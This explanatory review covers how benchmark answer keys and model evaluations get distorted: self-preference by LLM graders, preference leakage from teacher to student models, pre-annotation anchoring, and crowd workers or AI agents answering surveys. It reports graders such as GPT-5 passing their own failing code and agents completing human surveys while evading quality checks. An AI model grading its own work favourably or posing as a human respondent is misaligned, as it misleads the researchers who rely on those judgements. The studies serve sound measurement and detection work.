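Models can favour their own answers even when the grading criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models check answers against yes/no criteria that a program could also verify. In one experiment, the criteria were tests that a piece of code had to pass. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall,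 so the ratio compares small error rates. For code that was about equally hard to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15. A plausible reason is that the misunderstanding that caused the bug also keeps the model from noticing it when grading.

Results were much weaker for simple formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas, and only two of twelve models showed a statistically significant bias. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for how strictly it grades in general. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher, while two Llama models showed no self-preference. Using a panel of graders reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

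Hiding the names of the models does not seem to do much to stop graders from favoring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how graders ranked their own medical answers with how outside graders ranked the same answers. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than the outside graders did, and favored answers from its own model family by about as much. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%.

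Labels naming a text's author can affect grades in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after adjusting for quality and for how strict each grader was. But when the researchers attached labels, graders gave their own texts an average score of 5.16 if the label was correct and 4.60 if it credited another model. These results and those of Roytburg and colleagues leave the link between self-recognition and self-preference uncertain for unlabelled texts.

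### Preference leakage from teacher to student

A grader can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train new models on text written by stronger ones, and the new models pick up some of the style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this name to a grader's bias towards models trained on data from itself or a related model. They distinguish three ways in which the grader can be related to the model that wrote the training data:

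- **Same model:** one model wrote the training data and grades the answers.
- **Inheritance:** one of the two models came from the other, through further training or through training on its output.
- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes of one product line, such as GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared the trained models in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions. Both models that had supplied a pair's training answers served as graders.

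The preference leakage score measures how much better students do when their own teacher grades. Let w(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when teacher j is the grader, and let m(i) be the average of w(i, i) and w(i, j). For students i and j,

score = ½ × [(w(i, i) − m(i)) / m(i) + (w(j, j) − m(j)) / m(j)]

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher grades and 40% when the other teacher does, each student's average win rate, m, is 50% and the score is 20%.

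For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and about zero with GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar for the Qwen students. A score near zero means the two teachers graded alike, but they could still share a bias, because the score involves no human judgement of which answer was better.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

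| Grader and writer of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiment, a student wrote the training data for a new student, and the original teacher graded the result. The extra generation barely weakened the bias. The bias was much smaller between models of the same family, especially when the grader came from an older series.

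The graders did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' answers, so self-recognition does not explain these results. But a simple classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did have distinguishing features, largely in style and layout. In a later run, having another model rewrite the answers to remove traces of style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The bias was smallest on mathematics questions, where grading depends less on taste, and grew with the share of machine-written training data.

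The practical effect on public rankings is harder to judge. Li and colleagues looked at the three Vicuna models, which they count as students of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard graded by GPT-4, placed them on average 1.33 positions higher than LMArena did, where people vote. Three models are a small sample, and the two leaderboards differ in other ways. A wider check is difficult because most developers do not disclose their training data. For the same reason, an evaluator who picks a grader from a different company cannot be sure the grader is unrelated to the model being tested.

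### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Questions that every model can answer do not help compare models, so some benchmark builders leave them out. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of difficult mathematics questions, accepted a question only if at most three of five models solved it. Humanity's First Exam accepted a task only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, failed it at least once in four attempts.

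Keeping only the questions that a model fails concentrates mistakes in the answer key, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 95% of all questions correctly. It fails 48 of the 960 sound questions and is marked wrong on 38 of the other 40 despite answering them correctly. If the builder keeps those 86 questions, 44% of them have a wrong key, up from 4% of the candidates. With a model that is 99% accurate, the share would be about 80%, so questions selected with better models need more careful checking.

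Kelly and colleagues checked their tasks, starting with 315 families that each consisted of an original and four close variants. Four people tried each original without tools, and the researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the original. An audit of the remaining 251 families removed another 115, or 46%, for ambiguous questions, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. This left 136 families of four tasks each in the final test. The researchers do not say how many of the 115 had a wrong answer, but the audit shows how much faulty material can get through earlier filters.

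Such an audit is feasible for questions about coffee mugs, but expert questions are harder to check, and more errors may remain in them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark at the edge of human expertise, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

Even a few remaining errors in the answer keys matter under the strict scoring of Humanity's First Exam. Its main measure is the chance that a model gets all four tasks in a family right on four attempts each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of tasks correctly on a single attempt and reached 92.4% on the strict measure. A model that always answers correctly will fail a family if one of its answer keys is wrong. One wrong key in each of five families would lower that model's score by 3.7 points, about half the gap between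 GPT-6.2 Astra and a perfect score.

Models tended to fail on the same tasks. In one family of spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. Either a wrong answer key or a weakness shared by the models would produce this pattern. Kelly and colleagues say this family passed their manual check, which makes a shared weakness more likely.

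Because the tasks were selected from known weak spots, a model that fails 2% of them probably fails less often on everyday questions of similar difficulty. The models used for selection would be at a particular disadvantage, since some tasks were included only because those models happened to get them wrong once. Kelly and colleagues largely avoided that problem because 16 of the 18 models in their main results came out after they had finished collecting the tasks, and the other two came out during the last week of collection.

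The human comparison also has a selection effect, because the builders kept only original tasks that at least three of the four people tested had solved. Those same people solved 90.8% of the original tasks in the final version. Before that filter, the figure was 80.3%, and a new group would probably score below 90.8% on the final set. The reviewer who graded the answers to all 315 original tasks attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to mistakes by the people answering, rather than to a fault in the question or its official answer.

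Gemini's part in making the pictures and grading the answers does not seem to have given Google's models a large advantage, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first both on tasks with pictures and overall. A bias of a few points could still have gone unnoticed. To check the grading, Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers that Gemini had marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. The review did not cover answers marked right, so it could not catch wrong answers that Gemini accepted because it shared the tested model's mistake.

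## Human labels made with a model's suggestion in view

Annotators who see a model's answer first can pass on its mistakes, even if they decide every label in a dataset. In this practice, called pre-annotation, the model proposes a label for each item, and annotators accept, change or reject it. The label with the most votes then enters the answer key as a human label, because people approved it. Unless the dataset's builders keep the model's proposals, nobody can later tell which labels began as suggestions.

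The risk when an annotator reviews a model's suggested label is anchoring, in which a suggestion already seen pulls a person's judgement towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an uninformative number can bias a person's estimate. An annotator who would have chosen a different label on a blank form may find the suggested one acceptable and keep it, especially when several answers are plausible.

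### An experiment on conversations about vaccination

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. Their main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had written 20 labels for the themes that interested them, and an excerpt could receive several labels or none.

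A control group of online workers labelled the excerpts without help. Three other groups saw labels proposed by GPT-4. The first saw them as a line of text under the excerpt, the second saw the same line with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted on the form. Nobody took part in more than one group. Five people in each group labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

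The table gives the share of GPT-4's proposed labels that the annotators also chose, under this rule and two stricter ones. The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion.

| Votes needed out of five | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of labels. Most labels apply to only a few excerpts, so a model that never used them would still be right most of the time. The usual measure for such tasks is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also in the key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found):

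F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the key assigns a label to 10 excerpts and the model assigns it to 20, including 8 of those 10, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.53.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. The model's answers were the same in both comparisons. When another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's largest increase was on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. Its score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at 0.81.

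The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to show. One label marked speakers who had based their vaccination decision on data. The control group, by vote, applied it to 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives on the list. The group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19, the same number as for the wish to get back to normal. A health department reading that group's labels might conclude that statistics persuade people, though the control group's labels give little reason to think so.

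Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and reported understanding the task better. About 12% of answers to simple test questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so the people who saw suggestions had not simply stopped reading.

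### Why higher agreement is not a sign of quality

Dataset builders often report how frequently their annotators agree, reasoning that people who reach the same answer separately are probably right. That reasoning fails when the annotators have all seen the same suggestion.

Suppose five annotators answer yes/no questions with 80% accuracy, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of the questions, and the majority is right on 94%. Then all five see suggestions from a model that is also 80% accurate and whose errors are independent of theirs. If each annotator adopts the suggestion half the time and otherwise decides alone, each is still 80% accurate. But any two now agree on 76% of the questions, and the majority is right on only 86%. The majority vote corrects fewer errors because the suggestions make the annotators more likely to be wrong on the same questions.

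The same calculation for a model that is 95% accurate gives a different result for the quality of the key:

| | Model 80% accurate | Model 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the key, no suggestions | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the key, suggestions shown | 86% | 96% |
| Model's score, no suggestions | 77% | 90% |
| Model's score, suggestions shown | 93% | 98% |

With the better model, suggestions make the key slightly more accurate overall. They still make the model look better than it is, because the key's remaining errors are mostly on questions the model gets wrong. On those questions, the majority is right 32% of the time, compared with 94% without suggestions. Real annotators also share some errors even without suggestions, so voting usually helps less than in this example.

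Annotators were correcting labels suggested by a program, a practice called pre-annotation, long before language models. The builders of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically analysed English, tested it in 1993, as Berzak, Huang and colleagues recount in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). The Treebank's annotators agreed on 92.8% of word classes when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The builders concluded that correcting was faster, more consistent and better, and many later projects followed them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues warn in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) that studies reporting high quality from pre-annotation often measure quality by agreement between annotators.

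### Whether the model was right and the crowd wrong

GPT-4 may have labeled the conversations more accurately than the online workers did, in which case its suggestions corrected them. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment cannot rule this out because it had no expert labels for comparison, and unaided workers agreed with one another only to a low or medium degree. People can also easily overlook a relevant label in a list of 20, so some of the added labels may be ones they had missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what remarks reveal about their speakers, reports that a model produced an inference the annotators had overlooked. The Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

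Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, a closer match than either model had with the unaided crowd. Both models may have identified themes that the workers missed, or both may have interpreted the labels differently from the people using them.

The experiment shows that suggestions change the labels a great deal, and that a model's score against labels it helped to make is poor evidence of its quality, because the score would have risen whether the suggestions were right or wrong. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, since the task was deliberately ambiguous, the annotators had no special knowledge of the community, and both models are now several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer bad suggestions, but we would still not know how often people would notice the ones that remain.

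### Trained annotators and tasks with firmer answers

Berzak and colleagues tested anchoring on grammar, where written guidelines leave less room for opinion. Their five annotators were students with linguistics training who had prepared for two months and then analysed sentences for five more. For each of 360 sentences by learners of English, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected the output of Turbo, a parser (a program that analyses grammar), and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows how often each parser correctly identified both the word that a given word depends on and the grammatical relation between the two.

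| Parser tested | Key written by people | Key corrected from Turbo | Key corrected from RBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 84.9% | 87.9% |

The two parsers score equally well on the human key, but each beats the other by three to four points on the key that began as its own output. Each also scores two to three points higher on the key that began as the other parser's output than on the human key. Taking suggestions from a system other than the one being tested therefore reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because the systems share some mistakes.

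This experiment also offers evidence that the human labels were better. Where the keys differed, the fifth student chose between them without knowing their source, and preferred the human key to Turbo's in 62% to 64% of cases and to RBG's in 57% to 61%, depending on the type of label. Part of this advantage may come from extra work, since two people contributed to the human key and only one to each of the others. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where a student had approved an analysis that only one parser proposed. Where both parsers proposed the same analysis, it was 52% to 58%.

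Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced labelers, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The 30% error rate in the later suggestions may be far higher than doctors would meet in practice.

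A smaller experiment with a real product found no such effect among experts. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's findings and once without. At spots where the software raised a false alarm, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of their unaided readings but only 23% of their aided ones. For the three most experienced, the figure was 63% both times. The software also helped readers find real aneurysms, especially the least experienced, who found 69% without it and all of them with it.

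Beck and colleagues studied which wrong suggestions people miss. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had planted the figures but presented them as "according to the AI", and experts had already established the correct answers. Workers rejected 82% of figures with a misspelt number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% when they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to see the error. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, and workers made fewer corrections if they also had to type in the right value.

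Everyone in that experiment saw a suggestion, so the results cannot show how much of the failure was due to anchoring. Some of it was probably due to the difficulty of the task. In one table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

Annotators do not accept every suggestion a model makes. In a 2025 project on FrameNet, a detailed scheme for describing the situations that sentences evoke, annotators accepted 6.6% of a program's analyses unchanged and rejected 19.7%. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found little time saved and at most a minor influence on the annotators' judgement. Suggestions that obviously need work may be less dangerous than ones that are nearly always right. Developers could check this by recording how often annotators approve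 wrong suggestions, but many do not. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which describes a system for labelling signs of diabetic eye disease, acknowledges that its experts always start from the model's proposal and that nobody has studied how often they approve a wrong one.

### Help without a proposed answer

A model can supply information without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The fact-checking model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of workers was right 71.3% of the time.

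The researchers then gave new groups of workers different parts of the model's output for those 280 sentences. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided workers where the model was right but significantly worse where it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Workers who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages did better than unaided workers where the model was right (79% against 71%) and no worse where it was wrong (64% against 62%). For the full set, the researchers used the model's verdict where it was confident and a vote of workers who saw this evidence for the rest. This brought accuracy to 91.3%.

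Showing evidence helped at first, but in a later round, workers with more practice did no better with it than without it. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Another option is to withhold the suggestion until the person has answered. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their first judgement, which preserved a blind label and still let them use the model's labels to catch oversights. Researchers can also use such first judgements to correct a larger set of machine labels statistically.

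### Models choose the items and experts choose the labels

Experts can also use models to find the labels that most need checking. Models seem to disagree more on difficult items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where models disagreed.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* used models in this way to correct a benchmark that tests whether systems pick the right dictionary sense of a word. It started with 4,917 items whose labels other researchers had already corrected once. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the team flagged those where at least six of the eight answers disagreed with the existing label. That left 363 items for three professional lexicographers.

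The three lexicographers worked separately. For each item they saw the sentence, its context and all the candidate senses, but not the existing label or any model's choice. They could also mark an item unanswerable. The team had decided in advance how to combine their answers. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the label. If two found the item unanswerable, or all three chose different senses, the team removed the item.

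One item was the word "week" in the phrase "for the past week". The old label was "a period of seven consecutive days starting on Sunday", but all three lexicographers chose "any period of seven consecutive days".

By this rule 307 of the 363 items stayed in the benchmark, and 211 of them received a new label. The other 56 were removed, 27 because at least two lexicographers could not answer and 29 because all three disagreed. All three chose the same sense for only 36% of the reviewed items, and most of the retained labels rest on two votes out of three. This low agreement reflects the difficulty of the items more accurately than agreement produced by a shared suggestion would, though it would look bad in a dataset's documentation.

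The models could still have influenced the experts, because the review page highlighted senses that the earlier annotation or the automatic systems had considered plausible. The highlights were meant to make long lists of senses easier to read, and the instructions said that they were not hints and that the right answer might not be highlighted. The team did not measure whether lexicographers favoured highlighted senses, and did not repeat any reviews without highlights. One of the three lexicographers was also a co-author, although the rule prevented any one person from setting a label alone.

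The choice of items also favours systems that answer like GPT-5.5. A label could change only where most GPT-5.5 variants already disagreed with it, so corrections were likely to raise GPT-5.5's score and very unlikely to lower it. In the run used for the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 gained 190 items and lost 5, and its score rose from 91.8% to 95.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from slightly ahead at 92.1% to slightly behind at 94.9%, though the study treats the leading models as statistically tied.

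There is good evidence that the corrections do more than reward agreement with GPT-5.5. The score of Claude Fable 5, released after the flagging, rose from 91.9% to 95.2% with the corrections, and it did better than GPT-5.5 on the reviewed items. All these models could still share a bias, however. ConSeC, an older specialised system, gained only 0.7 points.

The larger gap is the 4,554 items that no lexicographer saw. If GPT-5.5 made the same mistake as the old label, nothing flagged the item, and the mistake is still in the key. As a rough check, the team counted the unreviewed labels that five other model families all rejected, and found 16 (0.35%). This count also misses any error that the models share with the key. The researchers therefore make no claim about the whole benchmark's error rate, and say they plan to put a random sample of unflagged items through the same review.

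## Annotators who use models without saying so

A dataset's designers can record which model suggestions they show each annotator, but not what an annotator gets from a chatbot in another browser window. Many annotators find work through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where buyers pay a fixed fee for each small task and see only the finished answer. A chatbot does many of these tasks well, and the fee is the same whether or not the annotator uses one. The motive is usually a small amount of money. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes survey participants who let software do the work to earn a few dollars.

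### Summaries of medical papers

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They repeated a 2019 task in which Mechanical Turk workers summarised abstracts of medical papers. The original researchers were studying what information people lose when they retell something, so a chatbot's summaries would have been useless to them. In the new version, workers were asked for about 100 words and paid one dollar for roughly four minutes' work. In June 2023, 44 workers submitted 46 distinct summaries.

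The team trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones, using 128 summaries from the 2019 study and 320 they generated with ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test summaries correctly. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and gave 15 of them (33%) a probability above 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two results.

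The task page also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which provided a separate check because the classifier did not use them. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier judged all five human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it judged ten machine-written. Pasting alone was weak evidence of model use, because 41 of the 46 summaries involved some, often of passages from the abstract itself. The records broadly agreed with the classifier, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers had chosen a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

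*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, found a rate of model use of about one third among 168 workers who had no instructions about AI. The team then split 720 workers between nine versions of the task. The table shows the estimated share of machine-written summaries for each version.

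| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut model use by almost half. The summaries that the classifier judged machine-written kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), so they might have satisfied a buyer who only wanted good summaries. They were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a similarity measure against 27% for the human summaries. That similarity is a problem in an answer key, as it is when every annotator is shown the same suggestion.

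### Newer estimates

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement so far. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users who had agreed to share them, with the workers' records on the platform. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.0% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise over time. About 68% of the workers had used it in a submission at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the form most labels take.

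The 30% and 1% figures for Prolific are not directly comparable. The 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, and few of them can have tempted workers to use a chatbot as strongly as summarising medical papers did. It could be somewhat too low, because Sehgal and colleagues could not see the other chatbots that three quarters of the workers also used, or somewhat too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average worker does.

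Asking workers whether they have used AI on studies produces a large underestimate. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever done so. But about 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as the observed workers had, the true share would be at least 43%. A technique that hides individual answers raised the reported share only to 14%, so embarrassment may not be the main reason for underreporting. Some workers may have forgotten a single use.

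Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found far more signs of AI use on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. In mid-2025, they ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. At least one of these criteria was met by 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used a model, but the answers support the flags. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants across the whole study named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, while only one of the other 153 participants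 named a scientist.

The effect on an answer key depends heavily on the share of labels that come from models. Suppose five workers label each item, and each uses a model independently of the others. If models produce 1% of the labels, they cast most of the votes on about one item in 100,000. At 8% it is one item in 220, at 30% one in six, and at 84% nearly all of them. Real use is less evenly spread, and a dataset that happens to attract several heavy users will be much worse than the average rate would predict.

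Some of these labels and texts reach finished datasets. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model use. More than half of those 44 excluded the affected responses, but six kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

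All these estimates come from open platforms or from researchers who use them. They are a poor guide to model use at companies that recruit specialists for labelling, where pay, supervision and task difficulty can be quite different.

### Programs that complete whole surveys

Since 2025, the debate has widened from people who consult a chatbot to programs that respond without a person involved. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answered surveys coherently and evaded the usual quality checks. The paper concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a person. The experiment showed that such programs can work, but it did not measure how many are in use.

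Two studies disagree about how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and classified 11–16% of those on Mechanical Turk as automated, but at most 1% elsewhere. Even the automated respondents looked more like traditional bots than language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

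Much of the gap may come from what each study counted. The tests behind the higher figures include typing measures that flag unusual speed or pasting, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer could fail them without using an autonomous program. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, criticise this literature for mixing chatbot-assisted people with autonomous programs. They also point out that a program that can finish one survey would still need to maintain a believable account on a platform for months. Their argument is reasonable, although Gordon, who co-wrote both the reply and the study with the low figures, works for Prolific.

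### Scoring workers without an answer key

Programs that detect machine-written text are of no use when the answer is a single choice. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method for such tasks that does not require the correct answers. It builds on peer prediction, which scores workers by how much their answers reveal about other workers' answers. For yes/no questions, it works as follows:

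1. The buyer has a language model answer the questions, and sorts them into groups by the model's answer.
2. For each question a worker has answered, the buyer picks a colleague who answered it too. The worker gains a point if they agree.
3. The buyer then picks another of the colleague's questions at random from the same group. The worker loses a point if the colleague's answer to it matches the worker's answer to the original question.
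4. The worker's final score is the average over each group, weighted by the group's size.

The subtraction in step 3 is part of ordinary peer prediction. Without it, a worker who called every comment harmless would score well whenever most comments are harmless. Zhang and colleagues add the sorting by the model's answer, which removes credit for agreement that the model's answer already explains.

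Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal judge whether 20 comments are toxic. The buyer's model calls ten toxic and ten harmless, and Cal copies a chatbot that gives the same answers. Ana and Ben make their own judgments. In each group of ten, each disagrees with the model on two comments, one of which is the same for both. Any two of the three then agree on 80% of the comments, so the buyer could not identify Cal by counting agreements.

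Ordinary peer prediction would not tell the three apart either. All three use each label half the time, so their answers to randomly paired questions match 50% of the time, and every pair scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The scores differ if the random question must come from the same group. Ana's and Ben's answers match by chance with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cal gives the same answer to every question in the group, so Ana matches Cal on a random question exactly as often as on the same one.

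| Pair | Agree on the same question | Match on a random question from the same group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 80% | 68% | 0.12 |
| Ana and Cal | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Ben and Cal | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Ana and Ben each average 0.06 across their two colleagues, and Cal averages 0. An honest worker who agreed with the model on every comment would also score 0. The method therefore measures what a worker adds to the model's answers, which is not quite the same as honesty.

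The example also assumes that the buyer's model and Cal's chatbot give identical answers. If two workers copy a different model, they will agree with each other in ways that the buyer's model does not explain, and the method will reward that agreement. The method can rule out every form of cheating only if the buyer's model accounts for almost all of the correlation between copied answers, and between copied answers and the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five models and found that it generally fails, even between separate runs of the same model.

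A weaker assumption is enough to catch workers who simply copy a model, or answer at random, on some or all questions. The assumption is that, after accounting for the buyer's model, two honest workers still have more in common than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest worker do. This generally held when the buyer used the same model as the copiers. A buyer who doesn't know which model the copiers used can calculate the score with several candidate models and take the lowest.

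Real datasets do not record which workers cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some workers in existing datasets with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

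| Labelling task | Ordinary peer prediction | With the model's answers taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better of two chatbot responses | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The improvement is large only for comparing chatbot responses. In the worst tenth of simulations on that task, ordinary peer prediction scored 0.43 or below, and the new method scored 0.77 or below. Some of the original workers may have used models, which would make both methods look worse than they are. The new method also needs many answers from each worker, and it suits subjective tasks on which human judgement is still the standard. If models become much better than people at a task, any agreement among human workers that the model's answers don't explain may come mostly from shared mistakes.

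### What prevention costs

Asking workers not to use AI is easy and seems to help a little. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who saw such a request and four of the 50 who didn't, but that difference is too small to be sure of. Requests can also stop AI agents. When the survey asked for people's own opinions, Anthropic's Claude browser agent refused to complete it in all 30 attempts, although Perplexity's agent finished it in seven of 30. Researchers almost never enforce bans, however. In studies that had explicitly banned AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions for which the researchers had decided whether to pay, and they had paid for all 60. Bans can also lower quality. The Prolific workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues told not to use AI wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords.

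Blocking copy and paste has more obvious drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of model use fell from 84% to at least 28%, but 29% of the responses were worthless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% had no keystroke records, probably because those participants had disabled the page's monitoring. Blocking also removes the best evidence of model use, so Xu and Malkin used different methods for the two estimates.

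Recording keystrokes without blocking anything preserves evidence of possible model use, but that evidence is easy to overinterpret. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, and many may have had innocent reasons. Screen recording and locked-down browsers are harder to evade, but they intrude on workers' privacy and cannot detect the use of a separate phone.

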